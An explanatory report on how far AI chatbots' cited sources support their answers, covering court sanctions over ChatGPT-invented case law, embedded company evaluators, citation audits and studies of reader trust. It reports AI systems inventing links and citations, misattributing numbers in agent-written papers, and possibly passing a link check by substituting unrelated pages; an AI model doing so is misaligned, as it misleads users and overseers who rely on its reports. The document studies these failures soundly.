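Courts have long made lawyers answer for what they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The duty is the same whether the lawyer, an assistant or a chatbot wrote the text. A lawyer therefore has to confirm that the cases a chatbot cites exist and read enough of them to know that they support the argument.

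The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research and got court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed a filing that cited the decisions without reading them. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the judge ordered an explanation and later fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

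The case supports both sides of the argument. The court could identify who was responsible, punish them and make them notify the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions. A voter misled by a chatbot has no comparable person to hold to account. But a named person had signed without checking, even with a professional license at stake. The invented cases came to light because the opposing side had a strong reason to look for them.

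In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a large law firm's filings in a federal court in Alabama contained citations that ChatGPT had invented. The judge concluded that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, removed three of the lawyers involved from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. Invented references have also appeared in AI-written reports outside the courts, where there is often no opponent to check them.

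A signature is most valuable when someone else is likely to check the work and the signer will suffer if it is wrong. Without both conditions, the signature may show only who approved the work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Experts and lawyers cannot review every answer a chatbot gives, so outside evaluators test the system that produces the answers. These evaluators need to be independent of the developer but also need access that only the developer can give.

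In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

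OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and request delays in publication.

Even narrow redactions can hide a lot of evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion, but they have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind it. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR has less to gain from a favorable result. Unlike a bank examiner, however, METR has access because the company agreed to it.

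Evaluations of a whole system also do little to help someone judge a single answer. If an evaluator finds that a chatbot gets one deadline in ten wrong, a voter knows to be careful but still can't tell which deadlines are wrong. The embedded evaluators mostly study whether advanced models could be dangerous or escape control, so their work has little bearing on answers about voting rules. The election tests that Gardner and de la Fuente and colleagues describe needed no inside access.

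### Claims that have no proof

Most questions people ask a chatbot are not mathematical. Lean could prove that five calendar days after November 3, 2026, is November 8, and that five business days after it is November 10. Only the first date is the correct deadline for an Arizona voter to fix a ballot signature. No proof checker can determine which rule the state adopted, so someone has to read the law.

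An election office is responsible for information about voting deadlines, but many other questions have no such office. A tenant who asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit could consult a lawyer, but may be using a chatbot because lawyers are expensive. Professional fact-checkers cover too few claims to fill the gap. A rule that people should rely only on proof or qualified experts would leave many of them with no answer, and some would use a chatbot anyway.

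The shortage of experts matters less when many people ask the same question. An official who corrects a deadline in the records that Democracy Works supplies to chatbots can help every voter who asks about it, while an expert who reviews a single chatbot answer helps only one reader.

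## Do the cited sources support what AI systems say?

A link helps a voter checking a deadline only if the page exists, gives the deadline and comes from someone in a position to know it. When an answer is wrong, the link helps explain the error only if the model used that page. Since 2025 researchers have tested these conditions on a large scale, usually by having one AI model check another's citations. Invented links are now a fairly small problem, and software can catch most of them. More often, the cited page is real and on the right topic but does not contain the claim.

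### Links to pages that never existed

Early AI search tools sometimes made up web addresses. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in March 2025. The testers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools tended to guess when they could not find an article. Some made up links or linked to copies on other sites, and the paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than the free ones did. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3.

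A dead link may lead to a page that once existed or to an address the model invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two cases with the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy from any date. In ten AI systems' answers to research questions, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented.

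The deep research mode of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps before writing a long report, had the highest rate of apparently invented links. It gave an average of 113 links per question, of which 13.3% appeared to be invented. OpenAI's deep research mode gave 41 links per question, and only 3.5% appeared to be invented, so a long list of links need not contain many false ones. Rao and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented. The ten systems are also out of date, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been replaced.

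Invented links are the easiest of these failures to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links, so the models could replace dead ones before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that had already failed. The program also checks only that a page loads, so a model could pass the test by replacing an invented link with a live page unrelated to the claim.

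### Real pages that lack the claim

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach more than 2 billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

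| What the cited pages contain | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 84.6% | A director's first Oscar, reported in the same words |
| The claim in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% | An end time for this year's Oscars, worked out from past ceremonies |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | A film's release year, which differs between two pages |
| The opposite | 2.7% | "Artemis II orbits the Moon", when the mission only loops around it |
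| Nothing on the point | 7.0% | A ticket seller that none of the pages mentions |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. An average overview contained 13 claims, so about 1.4 of them lacked support from its sources.

The same product did much worse on health questions. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Google returned an overview for 96% of them. They could check only about half of the 24,060 statements in these overviews. Another 21% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were mostly headings, small talk or statements whose cited pages would not load. A cited page supported an estimated 57% of the statements they could check. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head,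 which none of the cited pages recommended. The riskiest questions were the most likely to get an overview with no sources, at 17.6%, compared with 6.4% for the least risky.

Deep research systems cite far more pages, but their citations are less reliable than they look. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, the page was on the right topic, and the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

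| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicked on a few links in GPT-5.4's report and skimmed the pages would find almost nothing wrong. To find the fault, they would have to look for the particular figure or date.

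More searching made the reports worse on this measure. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers plausibly suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine, but the scoring method may exaggerate the fall. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and it judged each cited page separately. A sentence that correctly combined two pages would therefore fail twice, and a longer search probably leads to more such sentences.

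*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, assessed answer quality more broadly. It tested nine public search and deep research tools on 303 questions in August 2025. About half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the rest. The eight measures cover whether an answer is one-sided, overconfident or off the point, how many listed sources are uncited or unnecessary, how many statements no source supports, and how accurate and thorough the citations are.

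Citation accuracy is much like citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer included. If an answer could correctly have linked its statements to its listed sources ten times but did so only four times, its thoroughness is 40%.

Citation accuracy was between about 40% and 80% for nearly all the tools. GPT-5's deep research mode scored highest, at 79%, while the same model's ordinary web search scored 31%. Some results are hard to reconcile, such as those for Perplexity's deep research mode, where 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source but 58% of the citations were accurate. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the AI judge considered irrelevant to the question. The AI judge's decisions about support also matched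 people's only moderately, with a correlation of 0.62. The broad finding that many citations are inaccurate is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the tools.

### How failures add up over an answer

The largest of these audits is *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Ten models from five companies answered 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask experts about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. An AI judge compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence with the citation seriously distorted the source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12% to 45% across models.

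Even a low rate per citation affects many answers, because each answer has several citations. Claude Sonnet's rate was 13.1%, and it gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If every citation failed independently, the share of answers with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 83%

The actual share of answers with a failed citation was 63%, probably because failures cluster in certain answers. That is still most of the answers from one of the most faithful models in the test. These answers did not necessarily mislead anyone, since the failed citation may have been for a minor detail.

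### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents now run experiments and write papers about them, and readers have to trust that the numbers in those papers came from the experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the failures are usually not fabrication, though critics often describe them that way. It examines a public test in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems and an AI judge checked the papers for integrity. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed.

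The test's organisers had published all the agents' files, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, an agent might report 91% accuracy for one method when its files gave that figure for another. Searching the files for "91" would not reveal the mistake. In this sample, such a search failed to flag 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

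Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the result files. It certifies the number only if the match is clearly better than for similar numbers nearby. Of the 85 numbers it certified, people could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, and people could trace most of the others too. A failed check is a reason for a person to look at the number, because treating it as proof of error would reject more right numbers than wrong ones.

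The same weakness affects ordinary citations. If a chatbot gives Arizona's deadline as "five business days" and links to a long page that uses this phrase about another procedure, a word search will find the phrase and seem to confirm the deadline. A reader in a hurry might also take the phrase as confirmation.

### Sources that are poor or wrong for the question

A cited page can support a claim and still be an unreliable source for it. Seo and colleagues asked specialists to rate how suitable each type of source is for each subject. A personal blog, for example, would be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable sources. Blogs and social media made up 29% of all citations, company websites 21%, official institutions 18% and research 9%. For most models, the rate of unsuitable sources nearly doubled on subjects that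 can affect a person's health or finances.

Models that represented their sources accurately often cited less suitable ones. Claude Haiku's sources failed to support its claims in 12% of citations and were unsuitable in 30%. For GPT-5, the figures were 42% and 8%. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but models from the same company behave similarly, probably because they share a search system. The ten models are therefore little more than five separate cases, too few to show that improving support must make the choice of sources worse, or the reverse.

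Two answers with the same conclusion can rest on different evidence. All ten models gave the same answer to a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, most of which did not support the models' claims.

Researchers disagree about the quality of the sources in Google's overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that for health searches, the overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD, and less on government and academic sites, than Google's own top five results did. The cited pages also scored slightly lower on four of six quality measures. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for trending searches, where the overviews' sources averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the rest of the first page. Both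 findings may be right, because Google has especially strict ranking standards for health, which makes its top five health results harder to improve on than a full page of results about sport and entertainment. Xu and colleagues also rated whole websites rather than individual pages.

A respectable source can also be the wrong one for the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, although scores were 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a smaller test without answer options. Of the 1,497 errors, 39% arose because the chatbot found nothing relevant, and 33% because it found a different page on the same subject with different details. Only 3% came from misreading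 the right page.

In one case, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%. A reader who followed the link would find the answer confirmed, so checking whether the source supports the answer cannot catch this kind of search error.

Chatbots that cited sources more often were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six chatbots in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and ranked third. A comparison of only six chatbots could easily miss a modest connection between citation frequency and accuracy.

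### Whether the model used the page

Readers cannot tell from an answer whether its citations are faithful, so researchers change part of the model's input and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave small open models a question and five passages. After a model answered, they copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

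The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model would have repeated its first answer without the added words, so they must have caused the change. The experiment supports the conclusion that a few matching words can redirect roughly one citation in seven. Khan and Bhuyan go further and conclude that roughly one in seven is unfaithful, but some of the citations that moved may have been faithful before anyone tampered with the passages, and some that stayed may have been unfaithful.

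They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Van Dort and Heuss found that matching words also affected whether a small Llama model cited a document. They copied internal signals from a run with a relevant document into a run with an irrelevant one, and recorded which signals made the model start a citation. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When they amplified by 20% the parts of the model that promoted citation, they restored more than 90%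 of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model.

Some evidence is more favorable. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, tested whether a model had relied on a part of its input by hiding that part and measuring how much less likely the model's own answer became. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the passage it cited for a sentence lowered the sentence's probability by 0.35 more, on their scale, than hiding a random passage did. The most influential passage they could find by hiding each one in turn scored 0.40, so the model's citations to documents were fairly good evidence of what it had used. For audio the figures were 0.04 and 0.13, so the seconds of a recording that the model cited had much less to do with its answer.

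Legal reasoning is a harder test because a judgment is supposed to follow from the law it names. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same but changed the legal authority. For example, they might ask whether a prison had violated a detainee's right to private life, then whether it had violated the ban on torture. Seven open models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time.

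An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both rights or neither. In another task, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the model's choice changed in at most 22% of cases. But the surrounding text remained, and a careful lawyer might have reached the same conclusion from it. The experiment shows that a correctly named precedent is weak evidence about how a model reached its verdict, but it doesn't prove that the precedent had no effect.

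These experiments used open models, most of them small, because outsiders can control their input and inspect their internal workings. The evidence about Google's far larger system is only indirect. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that overviews whose sources better supported their statements were no more accurate than the others. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Perhaps the model wrote largely from its training and the system attached sources afterwards, but the sources themselves may also have been incomplete or out of date.

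### Why the rates differ so much

The share of claims or citations that passed ranged from 31% to 89% in these audits. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

| Audit | Questions | What had to support the statement | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending Google searches | Any page cited in the overview | 89% |
| Seo and colleagues | Questions for expert communities | The cited page, allowing for some distortion | 69% |
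| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | A page cited for that statement | 57% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Long research tasks | Each cited page by itself | 39–77% for the leading models |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Debates and expert questions | Each cited page by itself | 31–79% |

If two cited pages support a claim only when read together, an auditor who pools the pages will pass the claim, but one who judges each page separately will fail both citations. The audits that pass the most claims may be correct, but they are less informative about how much work a reader must do to check a claim, because the supporting page may not be the one cited beside it.

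The share of statements that sources support also depends on the questions asked. An earlier evaluation of Google's overviews by the AI company Oumi used the same checking model as Agnoli and colleagues. It rated 67% of statements as supported, compared with 47% in the health study before correction, so the difference must come from the questions, the method or changes in Google's system. A claim about who won an Oscar is short and appears in the same form on many pages, while a good answer about a drug's side effects has to combine several conditions.

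Some audits count individual claims and others count whole answers, and the results can differ widely. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested medical answers from models that companies have since replaced. Suzgun and colleagues cite it as finding that 30% to 50% of individual statements may lack adequate support, while Seo and colleagues cite it as finding that up to 90% of answers lack full support.

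AI judges also make mistakes, and a strict judge can make a system look much worse than it is. Agnoli and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 statements. People found support for 67 of them, and the judge accepted 51 of those 67. It also accepted 3 of the 33 for which people found no support. These figures give a way to correct the judge's overall result:

true share = (share the judge accepts − false acceptance rate) ÷ (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

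The judge accepted 47.1% of all the statements. Among the 100 statements used to check its accuracy, it accepted 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1%) and 51 of the 67 supported ones (76.1%). Correcting for these errors gives a supported share of (47.1 − 9.1) ÷ (76.1 − 9.1), or about 57%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

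An audit's results can depend as much on which model does the judging as on which system is judged. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the agents' papers with a different model, twice as many passed. Both judges still ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which suggests that comparisons within one audit are more reliable than its absolute numbers.

Seo and colleagues could retrieve pages from only 58% of the cited addresses, which adds to the uncertainty. Forums, which often block automated visitors, were especially likely to be missing. The researchers think including the missing pages would raise the failure rates.

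### A test that would settle the matter

None of these audits gives a current figure that applies across products. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and the September 2026 study covered only Google's overviews on health. A better test would put the same questions to the current consumer versions of several chatbots in the same week. Some questions should be simple and common, such as registration deadlines, and others should require several sources.

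Two people would label each claim independently, and an AI judge would only extend their work to a larger sample. They would record whether the link beside the claim supported it, whether any other link in the answer did, and whether the claim was true according to a reference independent of the chatbot's sources. They would also mark the claims that mattered most to the question, so that a wrong deadline did not count the same as a wrong office address. If 90% of claims had support, the margin of error would be about two percentage points for a sample of 1,000 independent claims and six for a sample of 100. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the sample would have to be somewhat larger.

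To test faithfulness, researchers could change "five calendar days" to "six calendar days" in a copy of Arizona's page, give the copy to a model through a developer interface, and see whether its answer changes. If the model still wrote "five" and cited the page, the number must have come from somewhere else. Outsiders cannot easily do this with a consumer chatbot, because they do not control the pages it retrieves. The companies could run the test themselves or let independent evaluators do it.

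## Do readers check, and do they trust the right answers?

When an AI answer gives the wrong voter registration deadline, a link to the state's page can correct the error only if the voter opens it. A good measure of calibrated trust is how often people accept right answers minus how often they accept wrong ones, but few experiments report both rates.

### How often people open the links

In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results at least sometimes, including 72% of those under 30 and 38% of those 65 and over. Readers rarely open the sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a cited link in about 1% of their visits to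 pages with a Google AI Overview. The true rate may be a little higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a more recent experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. The extension also hid Google's AI overviews from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside sites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people who could not.

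In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that share applies to searches with an overview, that is about three clicks per hundred overviews. The two groups rated information equally easy to find and equal in quality, so the people who opened fewer pages did not feel they were missing anything.

ChatGPT users seldom leave it for another site. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied desktop browsing in American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches, partly because many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks like drafting a letter or fixing code and contain no links. The ChatGPT rate reached about 13% when people were also browsing academic or technical sites.

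Agarwal and Sen found a much higher rate in a third group, whose searches they sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. These people clicked through to an outside site in about 30% of sessions. Many were probably trying to reach a site they already had in mind, because they no longer had an ordinary results page. Many people also dropped out of this group, so those who remained may not be typical.

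These figures don't measure how often people check answers, because someone may click a link to buy a product, or check without clicking by searching again or phoning the election office. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025 and found that looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways to check. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. These responses are consistent with the low click rates, since "some of the time" could mean once a month.

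### Trust in answers with irrelevant citations

Citations can affect readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own in March 2024. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer was followed by zero, one or five numbered citations, depending on the person's group, and hovering the mouse over a number showed the web address. Some people were given the top Google results for the answer as citations, while others were given random links from earlier participants' questions.

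People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was small enough to be due to chance. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random citations by 0.13, after adjustment for age, politics and other traits.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their data support a weaker conclusion. Making the links random removed about two thirds of the gain in trust, and the rest could easily be chance in a study of this size. Still, a random link has nothing to do with the answer, so it should have made people more suspicious, and on average it did not.

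Few people looked at the citations closely enough to notice when they were random. Participants hovered over a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976), and 58% of participants never did. People who checked an answer trusted it less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the experiment did not randomly assign people to check, so it can't show whether checking caused the doubt or resulted from it. Checking a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in later answers.

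The study also did not record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether they deserved the extra trust.

### Explanations and sources with wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from August 2024 in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and they made half of Theta's answers wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to real and relevant pages, some with both and some with neither.

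| What came with the answer | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the right answers were surprising and the wrong ones sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. This made people's trust better calibrated, but those who saw sources without explanations still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. Sources also made people more confident in their final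 answers, even when Theta was wrong.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, and these occurred naturally, so something else about those questions may account for part of the gap.

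As in the other studies, most people ignored the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one, while 45 clicked one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. They also spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. People who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, but they still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the pages were mostly accurate.

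Theta was wrong far more often than a modern chatbot, and this affects which design looks best. At Theta's accuracy of 50%, people would be right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the figures would be 69% and 74%, so the explanation would help overall. But someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. When a system is usually right, readers can easily lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gain by catching wrong ones, unless the wrong ones are especially harmful.

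### Confidence labels

A chatbot could tell readers which answers to doubt, so that they don't have to check every one. Warren and colleagues studied this idea in interviews, an experiment and their survey. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots the survey covered. One of those four has since moved to OpenAI.

In one interview study, eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. The label was meant to guide checking, but it would discourage one person from checking because they thought high confidence meant the system had already done it: "So I wouldn't need to do that".

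In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw the answer alone or with a confidence label, a more prominent label in its own bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

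People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. People shown a high-confidence label gave an average rating of 3.77, and those shown a low-confidence label gave 3.62. The researchers assigned these labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so a meaningless label affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did. High confidence raised the ratings of right and wrong answers about equally. Confidence labels could therefore help readers if they are well calibrated, but would mislead them just as easily if they are not.

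Answers with only source icons received the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. People trusted answers with source icons or a "high" or "low" confidence label slightly more than those with a confidence percentage.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right, after which the type of indicator had no clear effect on trust. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. High confidence in a wrong answer made the fall larger. Warren and colleagues infer that people ultimately judge a chatbot by its accuracy. That is plausible, but people who already know whether an answer is right don't need an indicator. A voter usually learns that a deadline was wrong only after missing it, so the ratings people gave before they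 were told are more relevant to real use.

The experiment also does not show whether sources help people who use them. It tested only whether the appearance of sources changes people's first impression, because the links in a screenshot don't work and nobody had to act on the answer.

### Disclosing the use of AI

Another kind of label tells readers that someone used AI, as European law now requires in some cases. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how such disclosure affects trust in people such as professors, managers, analysts and designers, and in organisations such as investment funds. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not.

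Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust after disclosure to legitimacy, since people saw using AI as a less proper way of doing the job. Trust fell by about the same amount whether disclosure was voluntary or required, and fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. It fell more when someone else revealed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

These experiments measured trust in the person or organisation, not whether readers became better at spotting bad work. A loss of trust that doesn't depend on the quality of the work can't improve calibration, because readers reject more good work along with the bad. If AI-assisted work is less accurate on average, some extra doubt is reasonable, but readers still can't tell from the label which pieces deserve it.

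People also have a reason to hide their use of AI, because those who disclose it lose trust, while those who stay silent lose it only if someone finds out. Disclosure still has uses. An editor may need to know which articles to check first, and readers may want to know for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### When checking is worth the effort

Nobody can check everything, so a low click rate is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* the cost of acting on the error, and *c* the cost of checking. The expected cost of accepting the answer unchecked is *p* × *L*. The expected cost of checking first is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, since some errors will slip through. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

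*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The table applies this rule to a baking time for biscuits and a starting dose of labetalol, the blood-pressure drug in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg, which could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The numbers are only illustrative, and all losses are in minutes for easy comparison. One minute is about how much longer people in the study by Kim and colleagues spent on a question when they opened a source.

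| | Baking time for biscuits | Starting dose of labetalol |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that checking reveals the error (*d*) | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of acting on the error (*L*) | 30 minutes to bake another batch | 10,000 minutes, or about a week in hospital |
| Expected saving from checking (*p* × *d* × *L*) | 0.3 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 1 minute to open a link | 10 minutes to ask a pharmacist |
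| Is checking worthwhile? | No | Yes |

The baker should check only if the chatbot gets more than about 7% of baking times wrong. Checking a drug dose is worthwhile if even 1 in 500 is wrong, and the threshold would be lower still if an error could be fatal. A voter's deadline is more like the drug dose, because looking it up takes a few minutes and missing it can prevent someone from voting.

The rule applies to each claim separately. Someone cooking for a guest with a peanut allergy may reasonably accept the chatbot's cooking time but check every ingredient in the sauce.

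People already seem to follow the rule roughly. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday ones. In the experiment, people also rated medical answers slightly less accurate than the others. But this was general caution about the subject, and it did not make them noticeably better at spotting the wrong dose.

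Readers can usually estimate how much an error would harm them, but they have much more trouble estimating *p*, because wrong answers look so much like right ones. They may also overestimate *d*, since the cited page often lacks the claim and a reader who opens the right page may still miss the error.

As chatbots become more accurate and *p* falls, fewer answers are worth checking under this rule, so readers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. This is acceptable for questions about biscuits, but when a rare error could do great harm, it is a reason to have someone else check the answer before it reaches the reader.

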